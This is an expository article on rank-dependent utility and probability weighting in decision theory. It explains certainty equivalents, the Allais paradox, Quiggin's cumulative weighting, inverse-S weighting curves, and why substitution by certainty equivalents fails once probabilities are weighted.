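# Rank-dependent utility and probability weighting: what their certainty equivalents mean

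## Expected utility, the certainty equivalent and the Allais choices

Rank-dependent utility (RDU) is a theory of choice under risk, where a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities but not which outcome will occur. In RDU, the value of a risky prospect is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and each outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank from best to worst. The economist John Quiggin published the first version in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility". In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman added the same kind of weighting to prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose.

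RDU modifies expected utility (EU), the prevailing theory of how a rational person should choose. For a long time, economists also usually assumed that people do choose this way. Under both theories, analysts often express the value of a prospect as a certainty equivalent (CE), the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the prospect. Its meaning is well understood under EU.

### Lotteries and utilities

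A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. Its expected value, the probability-weighted average of the payments, is 50 + 90 + 40 = $180. A sure amount is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1.

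Nothing obliges a person to find this lottery exactly as good as $180. She may care more about getting $200 instead of $100 than about getting $300 instead of $200. A utility function, u, captures such differences: it assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number to an outcome she likes better. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of these numbers:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

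According to expected utility (EU) theory, a person prefers (or ought to prefer) whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, she will prefer a gamble's expected value in cash to the gamble itself. This diminishing marginal utility is the only way EU can represent aversion to monetary risk.

Utilities come from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility depends on what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, this person finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. We can also choose other end points. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4,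 and the new scale represents the same preferences. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and different-sized degrees.

### Computing a certainty equivalent

A person whose utility for money is u(x) = √x has an even chance of receiving 100 or 0. The calculation has three steps.

1. Turn the outcomes into utilities: √100 = 10 and √0 = 0.
2. Average them with the probabilities: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is the lottery's expected utility.
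3. Find the sure amount whose utility is 5. Since √25 = 5, the certainty equivalent is 25.

In general CE = u⁻¹(EU), where u⁻¹ is the inverse of the utility function and converts a utility into the amount of money that has it. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) presents this definition as part of the framework of Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, the economists who developed the standard measures of risk aversion. The framework also includes the risk premium, which is a lottery's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. Here the expected value is 50 and the certainty equivalent is 25, so the premium is 25, and this person would give up half of the expected value to avoid the risk.

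We report the certainty equivalent, 25, rather than the expected utility, 5, mainly because 5 has no unit. Replacing the utility function with 3√x + 7 leaves the preferences unchanged but gives the two outcomes utilities of 37 and 7, which average 22. The sure amount with utility 22 is still 25. The change of scale therefore moves the expected utility from 5 to 22 but doesn't affect the certainty equivalent, which is in the units of the outcomes. As *Submodular risk measures* (2026) points out, the certainty equivalent of a sure amount is that amount itself, so the inputs and the result are on the same monetary scale.

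The certainty equivalent also ranks lotteries in the same order as expected utility, because utility rises with money. For example, an even chance of 64 or 4 gives the same person utilities of 8 and 2, an average of 5, and a certainty equivalent of 25 again. She is therefore indifferent between this lottery and the even chance of 100 or 0, although their expected values are 34 and 50. She prefers either lottery to any sure sum below 25, and prefers any sure sum above 25 to either lottery.

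Even under EU, a certainty equivalent depends on the person and her circumstances as well as on the lottery. Strictly speaking, the outcomes in the formula are her total wealth, not her winnings. If she already owns 576 and faces the same even chance of gaining 100 or nothing, she will end up with 676 or 576. The square roots are 26 and 24, their average is 25, and the certainty equivalent is a total wealth of 625. That is 49 more than she already owns, so the gamble is worth 49 to her, compared with 25 when she owned nothing.

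### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave EU a new basis in the 1940s by deriving it from conditions on preference. A person whose preferences meet the conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Modern presentations list four conditions. The first three are that she can compare any two lotteries, that her preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), and that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. The fourth, independence, is the one that matters here.

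The independence axiom requires that if a person likes one lottery at least as much as another, she still does after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. For example, the person with square-root utility prefers a sure 30 to an even chance of 100 or 0, which is worth only 25 to her. Suppose she now picks one of the two but receives it only if a die lands on six, and otherwise gets nothing. By independence, she should still pick the 30. The argument is that her pick matters only if the die lands on six, and in that case she faces the original choice.

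EU satisfies the axiom because its formula is linear in the probabilities. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts, so anything two mixtures have in common adds the same amount to both and does not affect which one ranks higher.

Mongin (2019) notes in *The Allais paradox* that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state independence as a separate axiom; it emerged gradually in the work of their successors. He adds that those successors also relied, mostly without saying so, on the principle that a compound lottery, whose prizes are further lotteries, is the same object as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, under this principle, a person who must roll a six to get a coin toss for 100 has a 1/12 chance of 100.

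### Allais's four lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in 1952 and published it the following year. His prizes were 100 and 500 million francs; later writers usually make them $1 million and $5 million. He asked for two separate choices. In one, the options are:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01

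In the other, they are:

- C: $1 million with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89
- D: $5 million with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Even a 1% chance of getting nothing from B looks like a bad risk when A guarantees a million. With C and D, they will probably get nothing either way, so D's 90% chance of nothing looks hardly worse than C's 89%, and D's prize is five times as large.

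No utility function fits this pair of choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Then:

A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two conclusions contradict each other for any values of the three utilities. Strong risk aversion or steeply diminishing marginal utility of money therefore cannot reconcile the choices with expected utility, because the theory can represent either one only through u.

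To see that independence is the axiom at fault, imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each lottery.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, both choices are between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Independence therefore implies that the shared payoff on the other tickets should not affect the choice, but it evidently does for people who choose A and D.

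Mongin shows that Allais meant the example as an argument about "the rational man", not as a survey result. Allais was arguing against Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage, the leading American defenders of EU at a conference in Paris in 1952. He held that very prudent people would choose A and D and that their choices were perfectly sensible. Most theorists did not read the example as an empirical refutation of EU until the late 1970s. That reading raises the question of how many people choose this way.

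### How often people make these choices

How often people make the Allais choices depends a good deal on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". Their tabulation includes three versions that the economist John Conlisk ran in the 1980s, which illustrate the range. With Allais's probabilities and imaginary millions, 43.6% of 236 people chose A and D, 6.8% made the opposite choices (B and C), and the rest were consistent with EU. In a pilot with small real prizes, nearly 90% of 49 people were consistent with EU. When Conlisk kept the imaginary millions but presented the lotteries in stages, the Allais pattern fell to 10.8% and the opposite pattern was more frequent, at 17%. Other experimenters have found the opposite pattern in a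 majority of people, typically where the risky option adds about as much chance of nothing as of the top prize, whereas Allais's own option B adds ten times as much chance of the top prize as of nothing.

There is a similar dispute about the common ratio effect, another of Allais's examples. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The lower chances are a quarter of the higher ones, so EU rules out this pair of choices. But people do not choose with perfect consistency. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the same amount of random error will reverse more choices between the scaled-down lotteries, and someone who follows EU with some error can appear to violate it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing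 Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore count the effect only where the more frequent choice switches. On this stricter test, 41% of 143 experiments still show the effect, and 7% show the reverse.

The classic experiments also cluster around a few sets of numbers. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asked 2,102 people for valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities. Near the classic values, they found both of Allais's effects. Across much of the remaining range, the common ratio effect was modest and the common consequence effect, the pattern from the four lotteries, was clearly reversed. Neither EU nor its leading rivals fit this combination. People do seem to violate independence, and in some settings often. This is a reason to look beyond EU, but it supports any one replacement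 less strongly than textbooks suggest.

### Letting probabilities enter non-linearly

Some defenders of EU answer Allais by describing the outcomes in more detail. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, because it comes with regret, and that the contradiction disappears once u reflects this difference.

Other theorists changed the formula. Under EU, one percentage point of probability counts the same wherever it falls. People who choose A and D seem to treat the step from a 0% to a 1% chance of getting nothing as large, and the step from 89% to 90% as small. A formula can allow for these choices if it passes probabilities through a curve, called the weighting function, before using them to average the utilities. McGranaghan and colleagues recount that Kahneman and Tversky used Allais's effects to motivate the shape of this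 curve in prospect theory. RDU is part of the same effort to change the formula.

A person who weights probabilities still has a certainty equivalent for every lottery with money prizes, a sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the lottery. Under EU, this amount can be used both to rank the lottery and to replace it within a larger problem. If an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth 25, for example, independence lets an analyst write 25 in its place wherever it appears. RDU drops independence to allow the Allais choices, so it is an open question whether a certainty equivalent means the same thing once probabilities are weighted.

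## How rank-dependent utility turns probabilities into decision weights

The obvious way to weight probabilities is to do it one at a time. Take an increasing curve w with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, pass each outcome's probability through it, multiply by the outcome's utility and add up:

V = w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ)

Psychologists used formulas like this from the late 1940s, and Kahneman and Tversky built the 1979 version of prospect theory on one. Such a formula can accommodate Allais's choices, but it can also rank a lottery above another that is plainly better.

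### Why weighting each probability separately fails

Suppose a person's utility equals money, and she gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.13. These are realistic figures for the curves that experimenters fit. She chooses between two lotteries:

- a 10% chance of 100, otherwise nothing
- a 5% chance of 99, a 5% chance of 98, otherwise nothing

The formula gives 0.19 × 100 = 19 for the single prize and 0.13 × 99 + 0.13 × 98 = 25.6 for the pair. So she would take the pair, although both its prizes are smaller and her total chance of winning something is still 10%. Splitting a prize raises the total weight, because two 5% chances have a combined weight of 0.26 and one 10% chance has a weight of only 0.19. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) use a split of this kind in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* to explain why economists wanted a different formula.

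Other curves produce the reverse error. If w(p) = p², an even chance of 102 or 101 is worth only 0.25 × 102 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.75, so she would prefer a sure 100. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) proves that some mistake like this must occur whenever the weights of p and 1 − p add to less than 1.

Both choices violate first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if its probability of paying at least a given amount is at least as high for every amount, and higher for some amount. Anyone who prefers more money to less has reason to choose the dominating lottery, whatever their attitude to risk.

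Choosing a different weighting curve doesn't help. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, draws each outcome as a column whose height is the prize and whose width is the weighted probability, so the total area is the lottery's value. Gradually lowering the tallest column shrinks the area, as it should. But when it reaches the height of the next column, the two outcomes become one with the combined probability, and their total width jumps from w(p₁) + w(p₂) to w(p₁ + p₂). The jump disappears for all pairs of probabilities only if w is a straight line, in which case the model reduces to EU.

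Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem in 1979. They limited their theory to lotteries with at most two non-zero prizes, and assumed that people notice dominated options and discard them before evaluating the rest. The pair of prizes above is within that limit, so only the assumption about discarding prevents the problem there. Bernheim and Sprenger report that most economists found this assumption ad hoc and that applications rarely use it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman listed violations of dominance as a fault of separate weighting, along with the difficulty of extending it to lotteries with many outcomes. The economist Jagdish Handa published a similar proposal in 1977, which Quiggin later called a "fruitful error".

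### Quiggin's repair

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, kept the curve and changed what goes into it. Instead of the probability of each outcome, he transformed cumulative probabilities. In the version used here, w applies to the probability of an outcome or anything better:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of getting it or something better, and apply w.
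3. Subtract w of the probability of getting something strictly better. The difference is the outcome's decision weight.
4. Multiply each outcome's utility by its decision weight, and add.

With the outcomes numbered from best to worst, so that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, the formula is:

RDU = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ)

where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁), and π₁ is simply w(p₁).

A person whose utility equals money and whose weighting function is w(p) = p² faces an even chance of 4 or 0. The probability of getting 4 or better is 0.5, so the 4 has a decision weight of w(0.5) = 0.25. The probability of getting 0 or better is 1, so the 0 has a weight of w(1) − w(0.5) = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The gamble's value is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1. Because her utility equals money, her certainty equivalent is also 1, half the expected value.

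A lottery with three equally likely outcomes shows the effect of rank more clearly:

| Outcome | Probability | Probability of this or better | w of that probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5/9 |

The lottery is worth 9 × 1/9 + 3 × 3/9 = 2 to her, while its expected value is 4. The outcomes are equally likely, but the worst has five times the weight of the best.

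If utility is not equal to money, we convert RDU back into money with the inverse utility function, as under EU: CE = u⁻¹(RDU). With square-root utility, an even chance of 100 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of 25 under EU. If the person also squares probabilities, the RDU is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the certainty equivalent falls to 2.5² = 6.25.

Splitting a prize no longer changes its total weight. A best prize with probability p has weight w(p). If we split it into two prizes with probability p/2 each, their weights are w(p/2) and w(p) − w(p/2), which add up to w(p). In the earlier example, the 99 keeps its weight of 0.13, but the 98 now has only 0.19 − 0.13 = 0.06. The pair is worth 18.75, slightly less than the 19 for the single prize.

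Describing a lottery in layers, as Bernheim and Sprenger do, shows why dominance holds in general. The three-outcome lottery gives 0 for certain, an extra 3 with probability 2/3, and a further 6 with probability 1/3. Applying w to these probabilities gives 3 × 4/9 + 6 × 1/9 = 2, as before. A dominating lottery is at least as likely to reach every layer and more likely to reach some, so an increasing w must give it a higher value. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) adds that the decision weights are all positive and sum to 1, so the value lies between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes. A certainty equivalent under RDU is therefore never above the best prize or below the worst.

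Quiggin derived his formula from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for EU. After others questioned the mathematics, Quiggin and Wakker (1994) showed in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* that a minor change to the axioms would fix it.

An awkward consequence of the repair is that an outcome's weight can jump when its rank changes. In the three-outcome lottery, suppose the 9 shrinks gradually. Its weight stays at 1/9 until the outcome falls below 3, then jumps to 3/9. The value of the lottery does not jump, because the two outcomes are equal when they exchange weights. Still, Wakker (1994), who otherwise argues for RDU in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, calls these sudden changes ad hoc and considers them the theory's main weakness. Bernheim and Sprenger looked for the changes in an experiment and found no sign of them.

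### Pessimism, optimism and the utility of money

Each outcome occupies a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length is its probability, with the best outcomes nearest 0 and the worst nearest 1. An outcome's decision weight is the rise in w over its segment. A convex curve such as p² is steepest near 1, so it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, which economists call pessimism. A concave curve is steepest near 0, so it gives extra weight to good outcomes, which they call optimism. For example, with the concave curve w(p) = √p and utility equal to money, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth √0.5 × 4, or about 2.83.

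Under EU, the utility function has to describe both how much a person values extra money and how she feels about risk. Cohen (2008), in *Risk Perception, Risk Attitude and Decision*, objects that these have no reason to coincide. RDU has a separate function for each, so someone can value each extra dollar less than the one before and still like gambling. For example, with u(x) = √x and the very optimistic w(p) = p^(1/4), an even chance of 100 or 0 has a value of 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 and a certainty equivalent of about 71. This person would prefer the gamble, whose expected value is 50, to a sure 70.

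Menahem Yaari studied the special case in which utility is linear in money and w alone determines the attitude to risk. He called it the dual theory because it reverses EU by transforming probabilities instead of amounts of money. The person with utility equal to money and w(p) = p² is an example. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives the value of a lottery as the integral, over all amounts t, of w applied to the probability of getting more than t. If this person has an even chance of 4 or 0, that probability is 0.5 for every t between 0 and 4, so the integral is 4 × 0.25 = 1. This value is an amount of money, so it is the certainty equivalent.

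### The Allais choices under RDU

Allais's lotteries were A ($1 million for certain), B (10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing), C (11% chance of $1 million) and D (10% chance of $5 million). The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the same formula as a theory of rational choice, illustrates them with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. With w(p) = p², the values are:

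- A: 1
- B: 0.10² × 2 + (0.99² − 0.10²) × 1 = 0.02 + 0.9701 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

A beats B and D beats C, the combination that EU rules out.

We can also ask which weighting functions allow it. Set u(0) = 0. Then A beats B if u(1) × [1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)] is greater than w(0.10) × u(5), and D beats C if w(0.10) × u(5) is greater than w(0.11) × u(1). Together these require

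1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

In words, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% must add more weight than raising it from 10% to 11%. Under expected utility, both steps add 0.01. With w(p) = p², the first adds 0.0199 and the second adds 0.0021.

This condition is not sufficient, because the choices also depend on the utilities. With squared probabilities, u(5) must be between 1.21 and 2.99 times u(1). If utility equals money, u(5) is five times u(1), so B is worth 1.0201 and the person chooses B over A. At least with this curve, RDU therefore needs some diminishing marginal utility as well as pessimism to explain Allais's choices.

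Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in choices with no stated probabilities. They offered 156 money managers prizes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 53% made the Allais-type pair of choices. To cover such cases, their theory assigns weights directly to events, then converts them into decision weights by the same subtraction.

### The part of independence that survives

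According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (1996), RDU satisfies a restricted form of independence, which holds as long as the ranking of states by payoff stays the same. Two gambles are comonotonic if no state pays more than another under one gamble but less under the other. Within a set of gambles that are all comonotonic with one another, a payoff that two gambles share in some state does not affect which of them is better.

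Take three equally likely states and two gambles that pay the same amount, c, in the third:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 3 | c |
| G | 7 | 4 | c |

Suppose utility equals money and w(p) = p². If c is 0, F is worth 2 and G is worth 2.11. If c rises to 2, it is still the worst payoff in both gambles, so both values rise by 1.11 and G is still worth more. But if c is 12, it is the best payoff in both gambles, and F is worth 6 while G is worth 5.89, so changing only the payoff that the gambles share has reversed the preference.

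F pays 2 more than G in state 1, and G pays 1 more than F in state 2. When state 3 is the worst, states 1 and 2 have weights of 1/9 and 3/9, so G's advantage counts for more. When state 3 is the best, their weights are 3/9 and 5/9, so F's advantage counts for more.

The Allais choices are similar. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in A and B, and nothing in C and D. Ticket 1 alone is the worst ticket in B, but it ties with 89 others in D. B and C are not comonotonic, because B pays more on ticket 12 than on ticket 1 and C pays less. Restricted independence therefore doesn't rule out choosing A and D.

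### The inverse-S curve

A convex curve makes the calculations easy, but it isn't the shape that experimenters usually find. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between lotteries and series of sure amounts, and fitted this function to the results:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains. If γ is 1, then w(p) = p and we are back to EU. At 0.61, the curve has an inverse-S shape, concave at first and then convex: w(0.01) is about 0.055, w(0.5) about 0.42 and w(0.99) about 0.91. (Some authors, confusingly, call the same shape "S-shaped".)

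Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity. Impossibility and certainty are natural reference points, and a change in probability has more impact near either one. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 example of Russian roulette, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to remove one of four, although either change lowers the probability of being shot by 1/6.

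Under RDU, whether someone with an inverse-S curve overweights a small probability depends on which outcome has it. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of the best outcome has a decision weight of 0.055, and a 1% chance of the worst has a weight of 1 − w(0.99), or about 0.09. But if there is a 50% chance of something better, a 1% chance of an outcome in the middle is underweighted, with a weight of w(0.51) − w(0.50), or about 0.005. Because the curve heavily overweights small probabilities of both the best and worst outcomes, it can make both lottery tickets and insurance attractive.

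The curve also meets the condition for Allais's choices, because going from 99% to 100% adds about 0.09 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.009. The figures at the extremes are less reliable, however. Tversky and Kahneman described their function as a good approximation only between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami argue that ignoring them is common, and cite people who fail to insure against floods and earthquakes.

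Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another popular formula from conditions on preference:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

Suppose a person finds $10,000 for certain as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and a 1/2 chance of $10,000 as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. This is a common ratio effect, since EU would require a 1/4 chance in the second comparison. Prelec's main condition, compound invariance, is that the pattern persists if the person has to win each gamble twice, or any other number of times, to get the prize, once we adjust the money to make the first two options equally good again. With two wins, if some amount x for certain is as good to her as a 1/4 chance of $30,000, then a 1/4 chance of x must be as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. The formula satisfies this condition because having to win N times raises each probability to the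 power N, which multiplies every (−ln p)^α by the same factor, N^α.

Every curve in this family crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, where it changes from concave to convex. Its slope there is α, so a smaller α means a flatter middle and steeper ends. Prelec also gives a version with a second parameter, exp(−β(−ln p)^α), which can cross the diagonal elsewhere and becomes p² when α = 1 and β = 2.

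### Weighting from the worst outcome upward

Some authors apply their function to the probability of an outcome or anything worse, and take differences from the bottom of the ranking. Wakker shows in the 1989 paper that the two methods can represent exactly the same preferences. To convert a function w that works from the best outcome downward, use

v(p) = 1 − w(1 − p)

For w(p) = p², this gives v(p) = 2p − p². In the even chance of 4 or 0, the 0 now receives its weight first, and that weight is v(0.5) = 0.75, as before. Applying the formula to v gives back w.

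The conversion turns a convex function into a concave one, so a concave weighting function can represent either optimism or pessimism, depending on whether it is applied to the probability of doing at least as well or at least as badly. The order in which an author lists the outcomes doesn't show which probability is used. Tversky and Kahneman, for example, list them from worst to best but apply the weighting function for gains to the probability of doing at least as well.

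Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, the successor to their 1979 version, divides a lottery into gains and losses relative to a reference point, weights each part with its own function and adds the results. It weights losses from the worst outcome upward, and its utility function is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, describe RDU as the special case in which the weighting functions for losses, w⁻, and gains, w⁺, satisfy w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p). The two theories also coincide when there are no losses.

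When there are losses, they can differ a good deal. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a person rolls a die, receives the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. The outcomes are 6, 4, 2, −1, −3 and −5, with an expected value of 0.50. With utility equal to money and w(p) = p², the RDU weights from best to worst are 1/36, 3/36, 5/36, 7/36, 9/36 and 11/36, and the value is −1.69. If we instead apply w to gains and losses separately, the weights are 1/36, 3/36 and 5/36 for 6, 4 and 2, and the same for −5, −3 and −1, so the value is +0.25. These weights sum to only 1/2, whereas RDU weights always sum to 1.

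The students' choices favoured separate weighting functions for gains and losses. All 25 gave an even chance a weight below one half for both gains and losses, whereas under RDU anyone who underweights an even chance of a gain must overweight an even chance of a loss.

### Decision weights are not beliefs

Decision weights under RDU are positive and sum to 1, as probabilities do, so they are easily mistaken for what the person thinks will happen. The psychologist Ward Edwards proposed the name "decision weights" in 1954 partly to prevent this confusion. The formula does not require the person to misjudge probabilities. Tversky and Wakker speak of "chance attitude", an attitude to probabilities that the person may know perfectly well. People may also misjudge probabilities, and Cohen reads w partly as a measure of perceived risk, which can differ between a driver and a passenger facing the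 same danger.

A person's decision weights can differ from her beliefs about probability. If a fair coin pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, the person with w(p) = p² gives heads a decision weight of 0.25. If the payoffs are swapped, she gives heads a weight of 0.75. She can believe in both cases that the probability of heads is 1/2. If her decision weights were her beliefs, she would have to think that moving the prize from heads to tails triples the probability of heads.

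## What a certainty equivalent keeps and what it loses

A person who weights probabilities by rank still has a certainty equivalent for every money lottery. As under EU, it lies between the worst and best outcomes, and she prefers the lottery with the higher certainty equivalent. Chew and Epstein (1989) use certainty equivalents throughout their study of several alternatives to EU, including rank-dependent utility.

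RDU loses the substitution property. Under EU, replacing part of a lottery with that part's certainty equivalent leaves the certainty equivalent of the whole lottery unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, treat this property as a version of the independence axiom.

They compare the axiom with the fact that replacing one of two objects on a scale with another of the same mass does not change the total. Experiments have put this fact about masses beyond dispute, but not the corresponding claim about lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never had to state the axiom because they mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries, and so already assumed that any lottery in a class can replace any other.

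### A coin toss between two prospects worth 1

Consider again the person whose utility equals money and whose weighting function is w(p) = p². An even chance of 4 or 0 is worth the same to her as a sure 1. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets that gamble or the sure 1. Overall, she has a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Probability of this or better | w of that probability | Decision weight |
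|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 8/16 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 7/16 |

The coin toss is worth 4 × 1/16 + 1 × 8/16 = 0.75. But if we first replace the gamble with its certainty equivalent, it becomes a coin toss between 1 and 1, which is worth 1.

The missing 0.25 comes from the curvature of w. The payoffs can be split into a first layer of 1 and a further layer of 3. The sure 1 pays the first layer with certainty, the gamble pays it with probability 1/2, and the coin toss between them pays it with probability 3/4. The average of w(1) and w(1/2) is 10/16, but w(3/4) is only 9/16. For the further layer, the average of w(0) and w(1/2) is 2/16, but w(1/4) is only 1/16. The total loss is therefore 1/16 of 1 plus 1/16 of 3, which is 4/16, or 0.25.

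Under EU, w is a straight line and the two calculations agree. If utility is linear, a coin toss between two prospects is worth at most the average of their certainty equivalents when w is convex, and at least that average when w is concave. For example, the optimist with w(p) = √p values the gamble at about 2.83, and a coin toss between the gamble and a sure 2.83 at about 3.04.

We can't tell this from the figure of 1 alone. Someone who follows EU with u(x) = √x also values the even chance of 4 or 0 at 1. She agrees with the person who squares probabilities about every lottery that pays either 4 or nothing, since a chance p of 4 is worth 4p² to both of them. But her expected utility from the coin toss between the gamble and a sure 1 is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so its certainty equivalent is also 1. She can therefore replace the gamble with 1 in the coin toss without changing the toss's value,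 while the other person can't.

### The right replacement depends on the other outcomes

A certainty equivalent can be too low a replacement for a gamble as well as too high. In the table below, the coin toss is between the same gamble and a sure amount, x. The last column gives the sum that would correctly replace the gamble in each case.

| x | Value of the coin toss | Value with 1 in place of the gamble | Correct replacement |
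|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 1.67 |

On its own, the gamble gives its 0 three times the weight of its 4. If x is between 0 and 4, it separates the two outcomes in the ranking, and the 0 has seven times the weight of the 4. If x is above 4, the gamble occupies the bottom half of the ranking, where p² is closer to a straight line, and the weights are 7/16 and 5/16. If x is below 0, the gamble occupies the top half and the ratio is three to one again, so that 1 is the correct replacement. (This last result depends on w being a power of p.)

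Raising x from 4 to 10 does not change the correct replacement, because the ranking stays the same. RDU satisfies this restricted form of independence, which Chew and Wakker identify as the common property of rank-dependent theories. Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, shows that the difference between the restricted and unrestricted principles is exactly what separates these theories from EU. A single sum can therefore still replace the gamble whenever everything else ranks above it, but that sum is 1.67, not the gamble's certainty equivalent of 1.

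### Which averages allow substitution

A theorem from around 1930 shows that no formula can weight probabilities and keep the substitution property. The theorem came out of a debate about averages, which *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) describes as a debate about certainty equivalents too.

In 1929 the Italian geometer Oscar Chisini defined the mean of several numbers as the one number that can replace each of them without changing some total of interest. Cifarelli and Regazzini give the example of a population that grows by 1.2%, 0.2% and 0.8% in three successive years. Its mean growth rate is the constant rate that would lead to the same final population, about 0.73%. According to Marichal's *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom* (1998), Chisini's student Bruno de Finetti objected that this definition is so general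 that a "mean" can lie outside the range of the numbers.

Mitio Nagumo and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed stricter conditions in 1930, and de Finetti extended their result to probability distributions the following year. In de Finetti's version, a mean assigns a number to every lottery whose outcomes lie between two fixed amounts, A and B. It has to meet three conditions:

- It is reflexive, so the mean of a sure amount is that amount.
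- It is strictly increasing, so a lottery that dominates another has a higher mean.
- It is associative, so exchanging part of a lottery for something with the same mean does not change the mean of the whole.

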